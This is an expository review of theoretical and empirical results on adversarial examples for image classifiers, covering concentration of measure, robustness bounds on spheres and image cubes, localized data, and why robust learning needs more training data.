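# Are adversarial examples inevitable? Theoretical limits on robust machine learning

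## What adversarial examples are and what "inevitable" could mean

An adversarial example is an input that lies within a set small distance of a normal one and that a machine-learning system gets wrong. In the best-known cases, an image-recognition program labels a photograph correctly but gives an absurd label to an altered copy that looks the same to a person. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are functions that assign an input (an image, an email, a file) one label from a fixed list. Engineers usually grade a classifier by its test error, the share of fresh, unaltered inputs that it gets wrong. Surprisingly, adversarial examples turn up very close to inputs that a classifier with very low test error gets right.

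Researchers have spent more than a decade building defences against adversarial examples. New attacks quickly broke most of the early defences, as Shafahi, Huang and colleagues observed in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018). Since 2018 theorists have proved that, under stated assumptions, no classifier can avoid adversarial examples, or that avoiding them takes far more training data. How much these theorems rule out depends on the meanings of "adversarial example" and "inevitable", and researchers have used both terms in several ways.

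Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a photograph's pixels that would make a neural network give it a chosen wrong label, and found one for every image they tried. In their best-known demonstration, they took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, classified correctly, and altered each until AlexNet labelled it "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

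Random noise reduces accuracy far less than crafted changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the classifier was still right 51% of the time. Crafted changes about one-sixteenth that size brought accuracy to zero. So the errors lie in pockets that random sampling almost never hits but a deliberate search finds easily. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data, so a quirk of one training run is unlikely to explain the errors.

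Computer-security researchers found adversarial examples through separate work. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, presented at a conference in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier read it as a 7, and then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. These detectors counted keywords in the file. An attacker can't easily remove keywords without corrupting the PDF but can add them freely, and five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector (one that adds up weighted counts). In this setting, a change is "small" if it is easy to make and leaves the malicious code working, whether or not a person would notice it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable.

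### Sizes and error rates

To prove anything, one has to replace "small" with a number. An image is a list of n numbers, a perturbation δ is the list of changes to them, and a norm turns that list into a single size. Two norms dominate the literature:

- The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

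The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can give very different sizes for the same change. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 3,072 coordinates. Shifting every coordinate by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of 1.74, while flipping a single coordinate from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both. A small ℓ∞ limit therefore lets the attacker change every coordinate, but only slightly.

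In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a reason to measure perturbations by their ℓ∞ size. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier shouldn't respond to changes smaller than that. They fooled GoogLeNet, another image network, with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest stored bit. They also explained how such tiny changes could matter. If a classifier computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m, then shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, even though the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

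(Neither norm really measures whether two pictures look alike to a person. They are stand-ins that make the mathematics possible.)

With a norm and a limit ε fixed, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define two error rates for a classifier f, where x is a random input and y its correct label:

- test error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]
- robust error = P[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y ]

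Robust error is never lower than test error, because x′ = x is always allowed. It counts every input for which some allowed x′ is misclassified, whether or not anyone can find that x′. An attack can fail even when such an x′ exists, so robust error measured by running attacks is a lower bound on the true value.

The standard defence, adversarial training, targets robust error directly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote it as min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where θ is the network's adjustable parameters, δ is the perturbation, L is the loss (a score for how badly the network does on an input) and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack that starts near x and repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving back within the limit whenever it exceeds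 it. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version with a single attack step, which cut a digit classifier's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, but multi-step attacks soon defeated networks trained that way. The weak point is that nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues found that many random restarts kept reaching about the same loss, which is decent evidence, though not a guarantee, that the search works.

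Adversarial training has made networks more robust, but at lower accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network that Bunzel (2026) lists in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of 186 defended models, reaches 75.28% at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The attacks differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The *VanillaBench* network classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended one.

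### Wrong compared with what?

Robust error compares the classifier's answer on x′ with the label of the original x. That is a choice, and other authors have chosen differently. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions. Write c(x) for the true label of x:

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's answer changes, whatever the truth is.
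- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier misclassifies the new point itself.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer on the new point differs from the original's true label.

All three usually agree on a photograph with an invisible change, because the classifier was right about the original and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. They disagree when a small change can alter the correct label.

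The definitions disagree even about a perfect classifier. If f = c everywhere, the classifier has no adversarial examples at any distance under the error-region definition, because there is no misclassified point to push an input towards. It can still have many under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits and the correct answer is "yes" if ten particular bits are all 1. Using a formula from Diochnos and colleagues, an attacker needs about five bit flips on average to change the output of a classifier that follows this rule exactly. The classifier's robustness is therefore about five flips under those two definitions, but infinite under the error-region definition. The changed output is not an error, because the correct answer has changed too.

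So "even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples" can be a deep fact or nearly trivial, depending on whether the perturbation changed the true class. The main theorems treat this differently. Shafahi and colleagues compare the classifier's output on the perturbed input with the original label, so their result covers perfect classifiers too. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) measures the distance to the nearest truly misclassified point, so its result doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

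### Concentration of measure

Both theorems rest on a fact about high-dimensional space that has nothing to do with machine learning. If we paint the northern half of an ordinary sphere of radius 1 and extend the paint 0.2 past the equator, measured along the surface, the paint covers (1 + sin 0.2)/2, or about 60%, of the sphere. If we do the same on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the paint covers more than 99.99% of the surface.

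Shafahi and colleagues use a known bound for this. In n dimensions, the points that lie in a given half of the sphere or within ε of it make up at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the surface. With ε = 0.2 and n = 500 the exponential is about 0.000046, and the bound comes to 99.997%. With n = 100 it is already 91%. (With n = 3 it gives only 40%, which is true but useless next to the exact 60%. The bound earns its keep in high dimensions.)

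This happens because most points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to the equator. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and a typical point is only about 1/√n above or below the equator. That height is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.045 in 500. In 500 dimensions, a step of 0.2 is more than four times the typical height, so it carries almost every southern point across. The step is still short compared with the distances between random points. When Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points on a 500-dimensional sphere, the closest pair were 1.25 apart.

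This fact is useful because it holds for any half of the sphere, not only halves with a neat edge. An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on how much a set grows when one adds all points within a given distance. On the sphere, no set covering at least half the surface grows less than a half-sphere does. The 99.997% figure therefore still holds if the painted region is scattered into specks or twisted into another shape. Smaller sets need a slightly longer step. In 500 dimensions, a round cap holding just 1% of the surface already reaches down to about 0.1 above the equator, so a step of 0.3 from the cap covers as much as a step of 0.2 from a half.

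This general phenomenon is called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal version, the concentration function. For each distance ε, this function is the largest share of probability that can lie farther than ε from a set holding at least half the probability. On high-dimensional spheres, the function falls exponentially fast.

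Now let the painted set be the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, or the inputs to which it gives any label other than "cat". Nearly every input is then a short step from that set, however anyone built the classifier. The catch is "share of probability". The sphere calculation assumes that inputs spread evenly over the whole surface. If the data are localized, meaning that their probability sits in a tiny part of the input space, then the few points the paint misses could be exactly the ones that matter. (Some papers call such data "concentrated", which is unfortunate, because concentration of measure is a different thing and here pulls the opposite way.)

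### Four claims behind one word

Shafahi and colleagues concluded that their title question, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is "ill-posed" because the limits depend on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker. "Inevitable" can stand for at least four claims, which differ in what would have to change to avoid adversarial examples.

One claim is that on some data every classifier has adversarial examples, regardless of its design or training. Shafahi and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for spread-out data. The only ways to avoid the result are different data, a smaller ε or a classifier that may decline to answer. Whether the claim holds for photographs is an empirical question, and human eyesight is a reason for doubt. People label photographs well, and an imperceptible change by definition doesn't alter their answer, so a robust classifier seems to exist for changes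 that small. This argument isn't conclusive (Diochnos and colleagues mention work on images that may fool people who have little time to look), and it doesn't apply at larger ε.

A weaker claim is that every classifier with some test error has adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues proved this for data on spheres, where a classifier can avoid adversarial examples only by making no errors. One of their networks, trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, reached a provably perfect solution with no adversarial examples. This offers less reassurance about practical systems, which always have some test error.

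The claim may instead be about learning. Schmidt and colleagues describe data for which a robust classifier exists, but no learning method can find one from a small number of examples, even when that number is enough for low test error. More data solves this problem, and the argument is about how much is needed.

The most modest claim is that adversarial examples affect only the networks people now train. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) fits this category because its result concerns one family of image networks. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out early on that a large enough network can represent a function that resists perturbation, but that training is not guaranteed to find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, similarly argues that a robust classifier may exist but be hard to find with available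 algorithms, and that concentration of measure is probably not the whole explanation of adversarial examples in practice.

The record of broken defences can't settle which claim is right, because all four imply that today's networks will fail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran extensive experiments on images of increasing resolution and still left open whether the cause lies in geometry and data or in network architecture. The proofs can show which ways of avoiding adversarial examples are ruled out under which assumptions. They cover three settings: data on spheres and in the space of images, two classes blurred by noise, and language models.

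## Proofs for spheres and images that errors lie close to most inputs

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues studied a task simple enough to analyse completely, in a paper often cited by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*. They drew random points from two spheres with the same centre in 500-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. Checking whether a point's distance from the centre is above or below, say, 1.15 classifies every point correctly.

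One network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues still found errors by starting from a random point and moving along the surface of its sphere in directions that raised the loss, so every point they tried belonged to the same class. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting point. This result is a counterexample to the assumption, behind several defences of the time, that adversarial examples lie outside the region where real data occur. With the same search, they found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

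Their Theorem 5.1 explains how such rare errors can be so close. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong.

1. By an isoperimetric inequality, the errors are farthest from the average point when they form a single round cap. Any other arrangement brings them closer.
2. On a high-dimensional sphere, each coordinate of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap holding a share μ therefore starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.
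3. Almost all points lie near the equator, so their average distance from the cap is about equal to that height.

The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. With n = 500 and a 1% error rate, this bound is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. It rises to only 0.21 at an error rate of about 2 in a million, 0.23 at 1 in 10 million, and about 0.4 at 1 in 10²⁰.

Real networks came close to this limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 of them, using three designs and five amounts of data, with four runs of each combination. The largest design had eight layers and 29 million parameters. In every network whose error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate. Making these networks much more robust would therefore require reducing their errors.

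The smallest design, a "quadratic network", could reach zero error. It squares the outputs of its hidden units and adds them up. After a suitable rotation of the input, its decision depends only on whether α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² exceeds 1, where the z's are the rotated coordinates and the α's are learned coefficients. The network is perfect exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Training with unlimited fresh data put all 500 coefficients in that range.

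With only a million training points, the quadratic network again made no errors on 20 million samples, but most of its coefficients were out of range (the paper gives 325 in one place and 394 in another). A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker can shift the length onto coordinates whose coefficients are wrong in the same direction. When training started from a perfect solution, it lowered the average loss but pushed coefficients out of range, and after 1,000 steps the attack found errors.

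### Any classifier on a sphere

Shafahi and colleagues dropped the assumption that the classifier makes errors. In their setting each class has its own distribution over a sphere of radius 1. Let V be the highest density of a class relative to an even spread, so that V = 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole sphere and V = 100 for one spread evenly over 1% of it. Take any classifier and any class c to which it assigns at most half the sphere. (At most one class can have more than half.) The proof is short:

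1. The points that the classifier does not label c cover at least half the sphere.
2. The bound for half-spheres given earlier therefore applies: at most a share √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere lies farther than ε from that set.
3. A member of class c is safe only if the classifier labels it c and no point within ε has another label. Safe points therefore cover at most that share.
4. Class c puts at most V times as much probability on any region as an even spread would. So a random member of c is safe with probability at most V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

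All other members of the class are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within ε. For n = 500 and ε = 0.2, the safe share is at most 0.000029 × V. If a class is spread evenly over 1% of the sphere, at least 99.7% of its members are unsafe. This lower bound falls to 71% if the class covers 0.01% of the sphere, and at 0.001% it is negative and therefore uninformative.

The theorem compares the classifier's answer with the original label, so a perturbation that changes the input's true class also counts as an adversarial example. The result is troubling only when ε is too small to cause such a change.

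### From the sphere to the cube of images

An image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Shafahi and colleagues derived an isoperimetric inequality for the cube from one for normally distributed points. Replacing each coordinate of a normal random vector with its percentile gives a uniformly distributed point in the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π) ≈ 2.5. Expanding a set in the cube by ε therefore covers at least as much probability as expanding the corresponding set of normal points by 2.5ε.

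The rest of the proof is the same as before. Let U be the highest density of the class, with U = 1 for an even spread over the cube. A random member of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The printed theorem mistakenly has 2π instead of π in the exponent, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the proof to correct it. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3%, however many pixels the image has. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, opposite corners of the cube are √3072 ≈ 55 apart, so a step of 1 is small by comparison.

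Other kinds of perturbation give different results. An attacker who may change any 150 of the 3,072 values by any amount succeeds against at least 99.8% of evenly spread inputs, by a separate theorem in the same paper. For the ℓ∞ norm, which most robustness benchmarks use, the guarantee nearly vanishes. The formula is the same as for ℓ2, but interesting values of ε are far below 1, and at 8/255 the bound is negative even for U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that grow almost as slowly as the formula permits, so a cleverer proof would not help much in general. (A sharper version does say something about classes to which the classifier assigns a very small part of the cube.)

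Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to attackers who want one particular wrong label. If every label covers at least a share v of the cube, the attacker needs an extra distance of at most about √(ln(1/v)/π). This bound is about 1.5 for 1,000 labels of equal size, and it doesn't grow with the number of pixels.

Shafahi and colleagues also listed ways to escape their theorems. A classifier could compress images before labelling them, or answer "don't know". Adversarial examples could exist but be too hard to compute. The most important escape is that a class could be concentrated in such a small region that U is enormous. If images lie on a thin surface inside the cube, U is infinite. Adding a little random noise to every pixel makes U finite, so the theorem applies to the noisy images, but U may still be far too large for the bound to be useful.

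### Do more pixels make images easier to attack?

Larger images are not necessarily harder to defend than small ones, even though the sphere results depend on high dimension. Shafahi and colleagues showed this using MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. They enlarged the images by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, and proved that the limits on robustness scale by a factor of b. If every classifier for the original images has adversarial examples within ε for some share of inputs, then every classifier for the enlarged images has them within bε for the same share, and vice versa.

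The proof converts classifiers for one size into classifiers for the other. It labels an enlarged image by averaging each block and applying a classifier for small images, and it labels a small image by enlarging it and applying a classifier for large ones. Enlarging multiplies all ℓ2 distances by b, and averaging divides the size of a perturbation by at least b. The enlarged images also have b times the ℓ2 norm, so robustness relative to the norm of the image does not change. In the cube theorem, U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the larger ε.

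Networks trained in the ordinary way on enlarged digits didn't achieve this scaling and were much easier to fool. Adversarially trained networks roughly did, with the tolerated perturbation doubling each time the side length doubled, so the ordinary networks' weakness came from their training. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 have 3,136 pixels, about as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, yet the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of this difference to photographs being more varied than digits, which would mean a smaller U.

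They called their title question "ill-posed" but suspected that the limits for complex images are "far worse than our intuition tells us". That suspicion is about U for real photographs, which they did not measure.

### Measuring the limits for real images

Gilmer and colleagues had already found that MNIST behaves unlike a sphere. A sphere has the same spread in every direction, but most of the variation among digits lies in about 100 of the 784 directions. They marked off the 1% of images farthest along the direction of greatest variation, and found that the average digit is 6.59 from that set. No theorem based on the error rate alone could therefore show that 1% error forces the average distance to an error below 6.59. An ordinary network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, much closer than any such theorem could require.

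Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this idea into a general method. For a given test error, they searched for a set that contains at least that fraction of images and grows as little as possible when everything within ε is added. A classifier that erred exactly on that set would have the lowest possible robust error. They searched over combinations of boxes for ℓ∞ and of balls for ℓ2, and proved that their estimates converge to the true limit as the number of images and shapes grows. The table compares the best sets they found with robust networks of the time.

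| Images and limit on the perturbation | Best set: test error | Best set: robust error | Trained network: test error | Trained network: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

The network for digits under ℓ∞ perturbations was close to its estimated limit, but the other two were far from theirs. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure can't be the only reason networks are vulnerable. The gap on CIFAR-10 has since narrowed. The most robust network in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* has a robust error of about 25%, while the best error set that Mahloujifar and colleagues found at a similar test error had a robust error of 18%.

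These sets may be unrealistic, though. Zhang and Evans (2021) pointed out in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that the search ignores labels. For two overlapping clouds of points, the set that grows least is at the far end of one cloud, where every sensible classifier is right. Actual classifiers make their errors on ambiguous images near the boundary between classes, and more images lie close to those errors.

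To account for this, Zhang and Evans used a dataset in which many people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. They scored an image's uncertainty from 0 (everyone chose the official label) to 2 (everyone chose the same other label). The images that leading robust networks misclassified had an average uncertainty of 0.17 to 0.23, compared with an average below 0.1 for all test images. Zhang and Evans then repeated the search but allowed only sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For a classifier with 8% test error, the highest possible robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from about 90% to 82%. The best network of the time reached 66%, and the *VanillaBench* network reaches 75%.

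I would not treat 82% as a firm upper limit, because a better search could find a set that grows less. The figure also applies only to classifiers with that much error on images that confuse people.

### Localized data

The cube theorem fails for localized data, and Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that robustness requires such data. Suppose inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 and some classifier has robust error of at most δ at ℓ2 distance ε. Then at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability in a region whose volume is at most C · exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

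The reason is that a robustly classified point must lie at least ε inside the region with its label, and shrinking a high-dimensional region by ε removes nearly all of its volume. A ball of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, shrunk to radius 0.9, keeps about 10⁻²³ of its volume. (The result says little when C is large. If 95% of the images show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is very robust, and the dogs need not be very localized.)

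Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore also required the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own region, and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has robust error of at most δ + γ. Roughly, it gives each region's label to everything within ε of that region. The proof shows that this classifier exists but gives no general method for learning it.

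Pal and colleagues argue from the robustness of human eyesight that photographs are probably localized. If a theorem about every classifier implies that imperceptible changes fool people too, one of its assumptions is probably false for photographs. The same objection applies to a 2018 theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, which can hold even when images are localized. As Mahloujifar and colleagues describe it, that theorem assumes that a smooth function turns normally distributed random vectors into images. The images may fill only a tiny part of the cube, but a small change to a vector still produces a small change in its image, so concentration among the vectors carries over to the images. The size of the perturbations depends on how smooth the function is.

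Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization directly. They fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary, and wrote its volume as exp(−λn). The density must then reach at least exp(λn) somewhere, and the cube bound becomes at best

1 − exp(λn − πε²)/(2πε)

For 32 × 32 colour photographs of vegetable seeds, n is 3,072 and λ averaged 0.80. The bound rises above zero only once ε reaches about 28, half the cube's diagonal of 55, so it gives no information about small changes. A perturbation of that size can turn any image into a uniform grey square. At 96 × 96, λ averaged 2.91, and the bound rises above zero only once ε reaches about 160, close to the full diagonal of 166.

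The measurement is rough. The seed dataset has only 300 images per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated about 30,000 flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies to get a box with nonzero volume. But λ would have to be about 30 times smaller, below 0.03, for the bound to be informative at ε = 5. The bound therefore does not prove that classifiers are vulnerable here. The result does not prove that a robust classifier exists either, because they could not measure whether the classes are also well separated.

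### What happens in trained networks

The same researchers then trained 192 networks, one for each combination of three image datasets, four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, four architectures and four training or defence methods. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to make each network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust networks, the required change fell about 6-fold from the lowest to the highest resolution on food photographs, and more than 20-fold on identifying which AI system had generated an image.

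This is compatible with the theorem about enlarged digits because that theorem concerns total ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the product of n and the mean squared change. For the most robust food classifier, the total distance rose 2.6-fold, from 1.97 at 64 × 64 to 5.22 at 400 × 400, while the side length grew 6.25-fold.

The averaging argument implies that shrinking each large photograph to 64 × 64 and giving it to the low-resolution network could have produced a better result. Fooling that combination should take a total distance of about 6.25 × 1.97, or 12.3, although the classifier would lose whatever accuracy the fine detail provides. The extra pixels therefore don't force the loss of robustness on this dataset, and the network or its training is the more likely cause.

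Some recent proofs assume little about the data. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, applied an isoperimetric inequality to rotations of the input to show that image networks with random weights have adversarial examples close to typical inputs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* reduced the distance to about 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the number of input values. It also proved that a single step of gradient descent finds the example, but neither proof covers trained networks.

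## Proofs for two noisy classes that robustness needs more data

The theorems about spheres and cubes apply to trained classifiers regardless of how much data they were trained on. Theorists have also studied sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error. Schmidt and colleagues devised a task on which one training example is enough for a test error below 1%, but reaching a low robust error takes many more.

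### Two overlapping clouds

In this task, each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. The inputs are normally distributed around a point θ for one class and −θ for the other, and the learner does not know θ. The length of θ is √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). For large d, this much noise means that any single coordinate is little help in identifying the class, but a classifier can still identify it by combining all the coordinates.

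A simple learner multiplies each example by its label, averages the results to get a list of weights w, and labels a new input x by the sign of w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. An attacker may shift every coordinate of x by up to ε. The need for more data then follows in four steps:

1. With n examples, each weight is the matching coordinate of θ plus leftover noise of about σ/√n.
2. On an unaltered input, the θ parts contribute about d to the sum, with the correct sign. The noise contributes only about σ²√(d/n), because its terms have random signs and mostly cancel. Since σ² is proportional to √d, this is only a fraction of d even when n = 1, provided the constant in σ is small enough.
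3. The attacker shifts each coordinate against the sign of its weight, so nothing cancels. While noise dominates the weights, the shifts lower the sum by about 0.8εdσ/√n, where 0.8 is the average size of a standard normal variable.
4. The answer survives only if this loss is smaller than d, which requires n > 0.64ε²σ². That number grows in proportion to ε²√d.

With d = 3,072 (the size of a CIFAR-10 image), σ = 4.5, ε = 0.5 and every coordinate of θ equal to 1 or −1, training on one example gives a test error of about 0.4% but a robust error of about 99%. Four examples reduce the robust error to about 50%, and twelve reduce it to about 0.6%. A learner that knew θ exactly would have a robust error below one in a billion, so a robust classifier exists and the only obstacle is learning it from the examples.

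### Why no learner does much better

A cleverer method might conceivably need far less data than simple averaging. Schmidt and colleagues ruled this out, apart from a logarithmic factor. Their proof assumes that θ itself comes from a standard normal distribution:

1. After n examples, all that any learner can know about θ is a normal distribution around some point m, which is a shrunken version of the average w.
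2. Given those examples, the next member of class +1 follows a normal distribution with its centre at m. The next member of class −1 follows one with its centre at −m and the same spread.
3. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every member of class +1 and add m to every member of class −1. Both classes then follow the same distribution, with its centre at zero.
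4. No classifier can tell two identical distributions apart, so every classifier gets half of the shifted inputs wrong on average.

The coordinates of m are typically about √n/σ in size, and the largest is about √(2 ln d) times that. The attack therefore works until n reaches a constant times ε²σ²/ln d, which is of order ε²√d/log d.

The shift m depends on the training data but not on the learner, so one perturbation per class fools every classifier trained on the same examples. Szegedy and colleagues likewise found that many of their altered images fooled more than one network.

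For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55, but this describes how the data requirement grows, not how many examples are needed. With the noise and ε of the example above, the proved lower bound is too weak at d = 3,072 to rule out learning from a single example. The bound also averages over all possible θ, so a learner with good prior assumptions about θ could need fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues note that image networks already build in some assumptions of this kind, and that real images may be less noisy than the clouds. Simple data models like this one are common in the field. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers and found that most of the formal results rely on simple synthetic distributions.

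### Black-and-white data

Schmidt and colleagues also found a task on which robustness needs no extra data. Every coordinate is either +1 or −1. For class +1, each coordinate matches a hidden pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, and for class −1 it matches the opposite pattern with the same probability. With τ of order d^(−1/4), one example again gives a test error below 1%.

Linear classifiers, such as the averaging one above, still need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier can first replace every positive number with +1 and every negative number with −1. An attacker who shifts coordinates by less than 1 cannot change their signs, so this step removes the perturbation. One example is then enough to bring the robust error below 1% as well.

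MNIST digits resemble this second task because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt and colleagues gave an MNIST network a fixed first layer that applies thresholds, the network needed far fewer examples to become robust. Even with ordinary training, it came close to the best robustness achieved at the time for an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

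They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more training images than reaching the same accuracy on unaltered images. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

Results on CIFAR-10 were the clearest sign that learning was the problem. An adversarially trained network classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones, which was the best published robust accuracy in 2018. It classified about 87% of new images correctly when they were unaltered, so the drop came mostly from its robustness failing to carry over. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images, might be too small.

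### What more data has bought

Labelling images is expensive, but most of the extra data doesn't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to guess labels for new ones, and then trained a robust classifier on all of them. They proved that in the two-cloud task this method achieves robustness with only as many labelled examples as low test error requires, and the additional examples can all be unlabelled. The guesses can be fairly poor, because the wrong ones only partly cancel the right ones in the average, which still points towards θ.

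In practice, they added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and reached 62.5% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, about five points above the best earlier result in their comparison. (The leaderboard RobustBench lists the same model at 59.53% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks.) Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset gave 0% robust accuracy, so the data helped only in combination with adversarial training. On SVHN, 531,000 extra images without labels added 4 to 10 points, and supplying the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also found, independently, that unlabelled images on CIFAR-10 gave over 95% of the improvement expected from the same number of labelled images.

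Later researchers generated their extra images with AI. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network on 300 million distinct synthetic images and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They also trained many smaller networks on different amounts and qualities of data, and fitted formulas for how robustness improves with scale. The formulas predict a plateau near 90%. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time, even with unlimited data.

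The plateau may be due more to the benchmark than to the networks. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team looked at the 2,629 altered images that their best network got wrong, and they often got them wrong too. The team judged 727 of these images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class, and some clearly showed a different one. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%. If people would correctly classify all the altered images that the network got right, human accuracy would be about 90.5%. This is a rough estimate from three people who knew the project, but it suggests that a change of 8/255 is large enough to alter what some of these tiny images show, so a classifier that scored 100% would have to disagree with people about those images.

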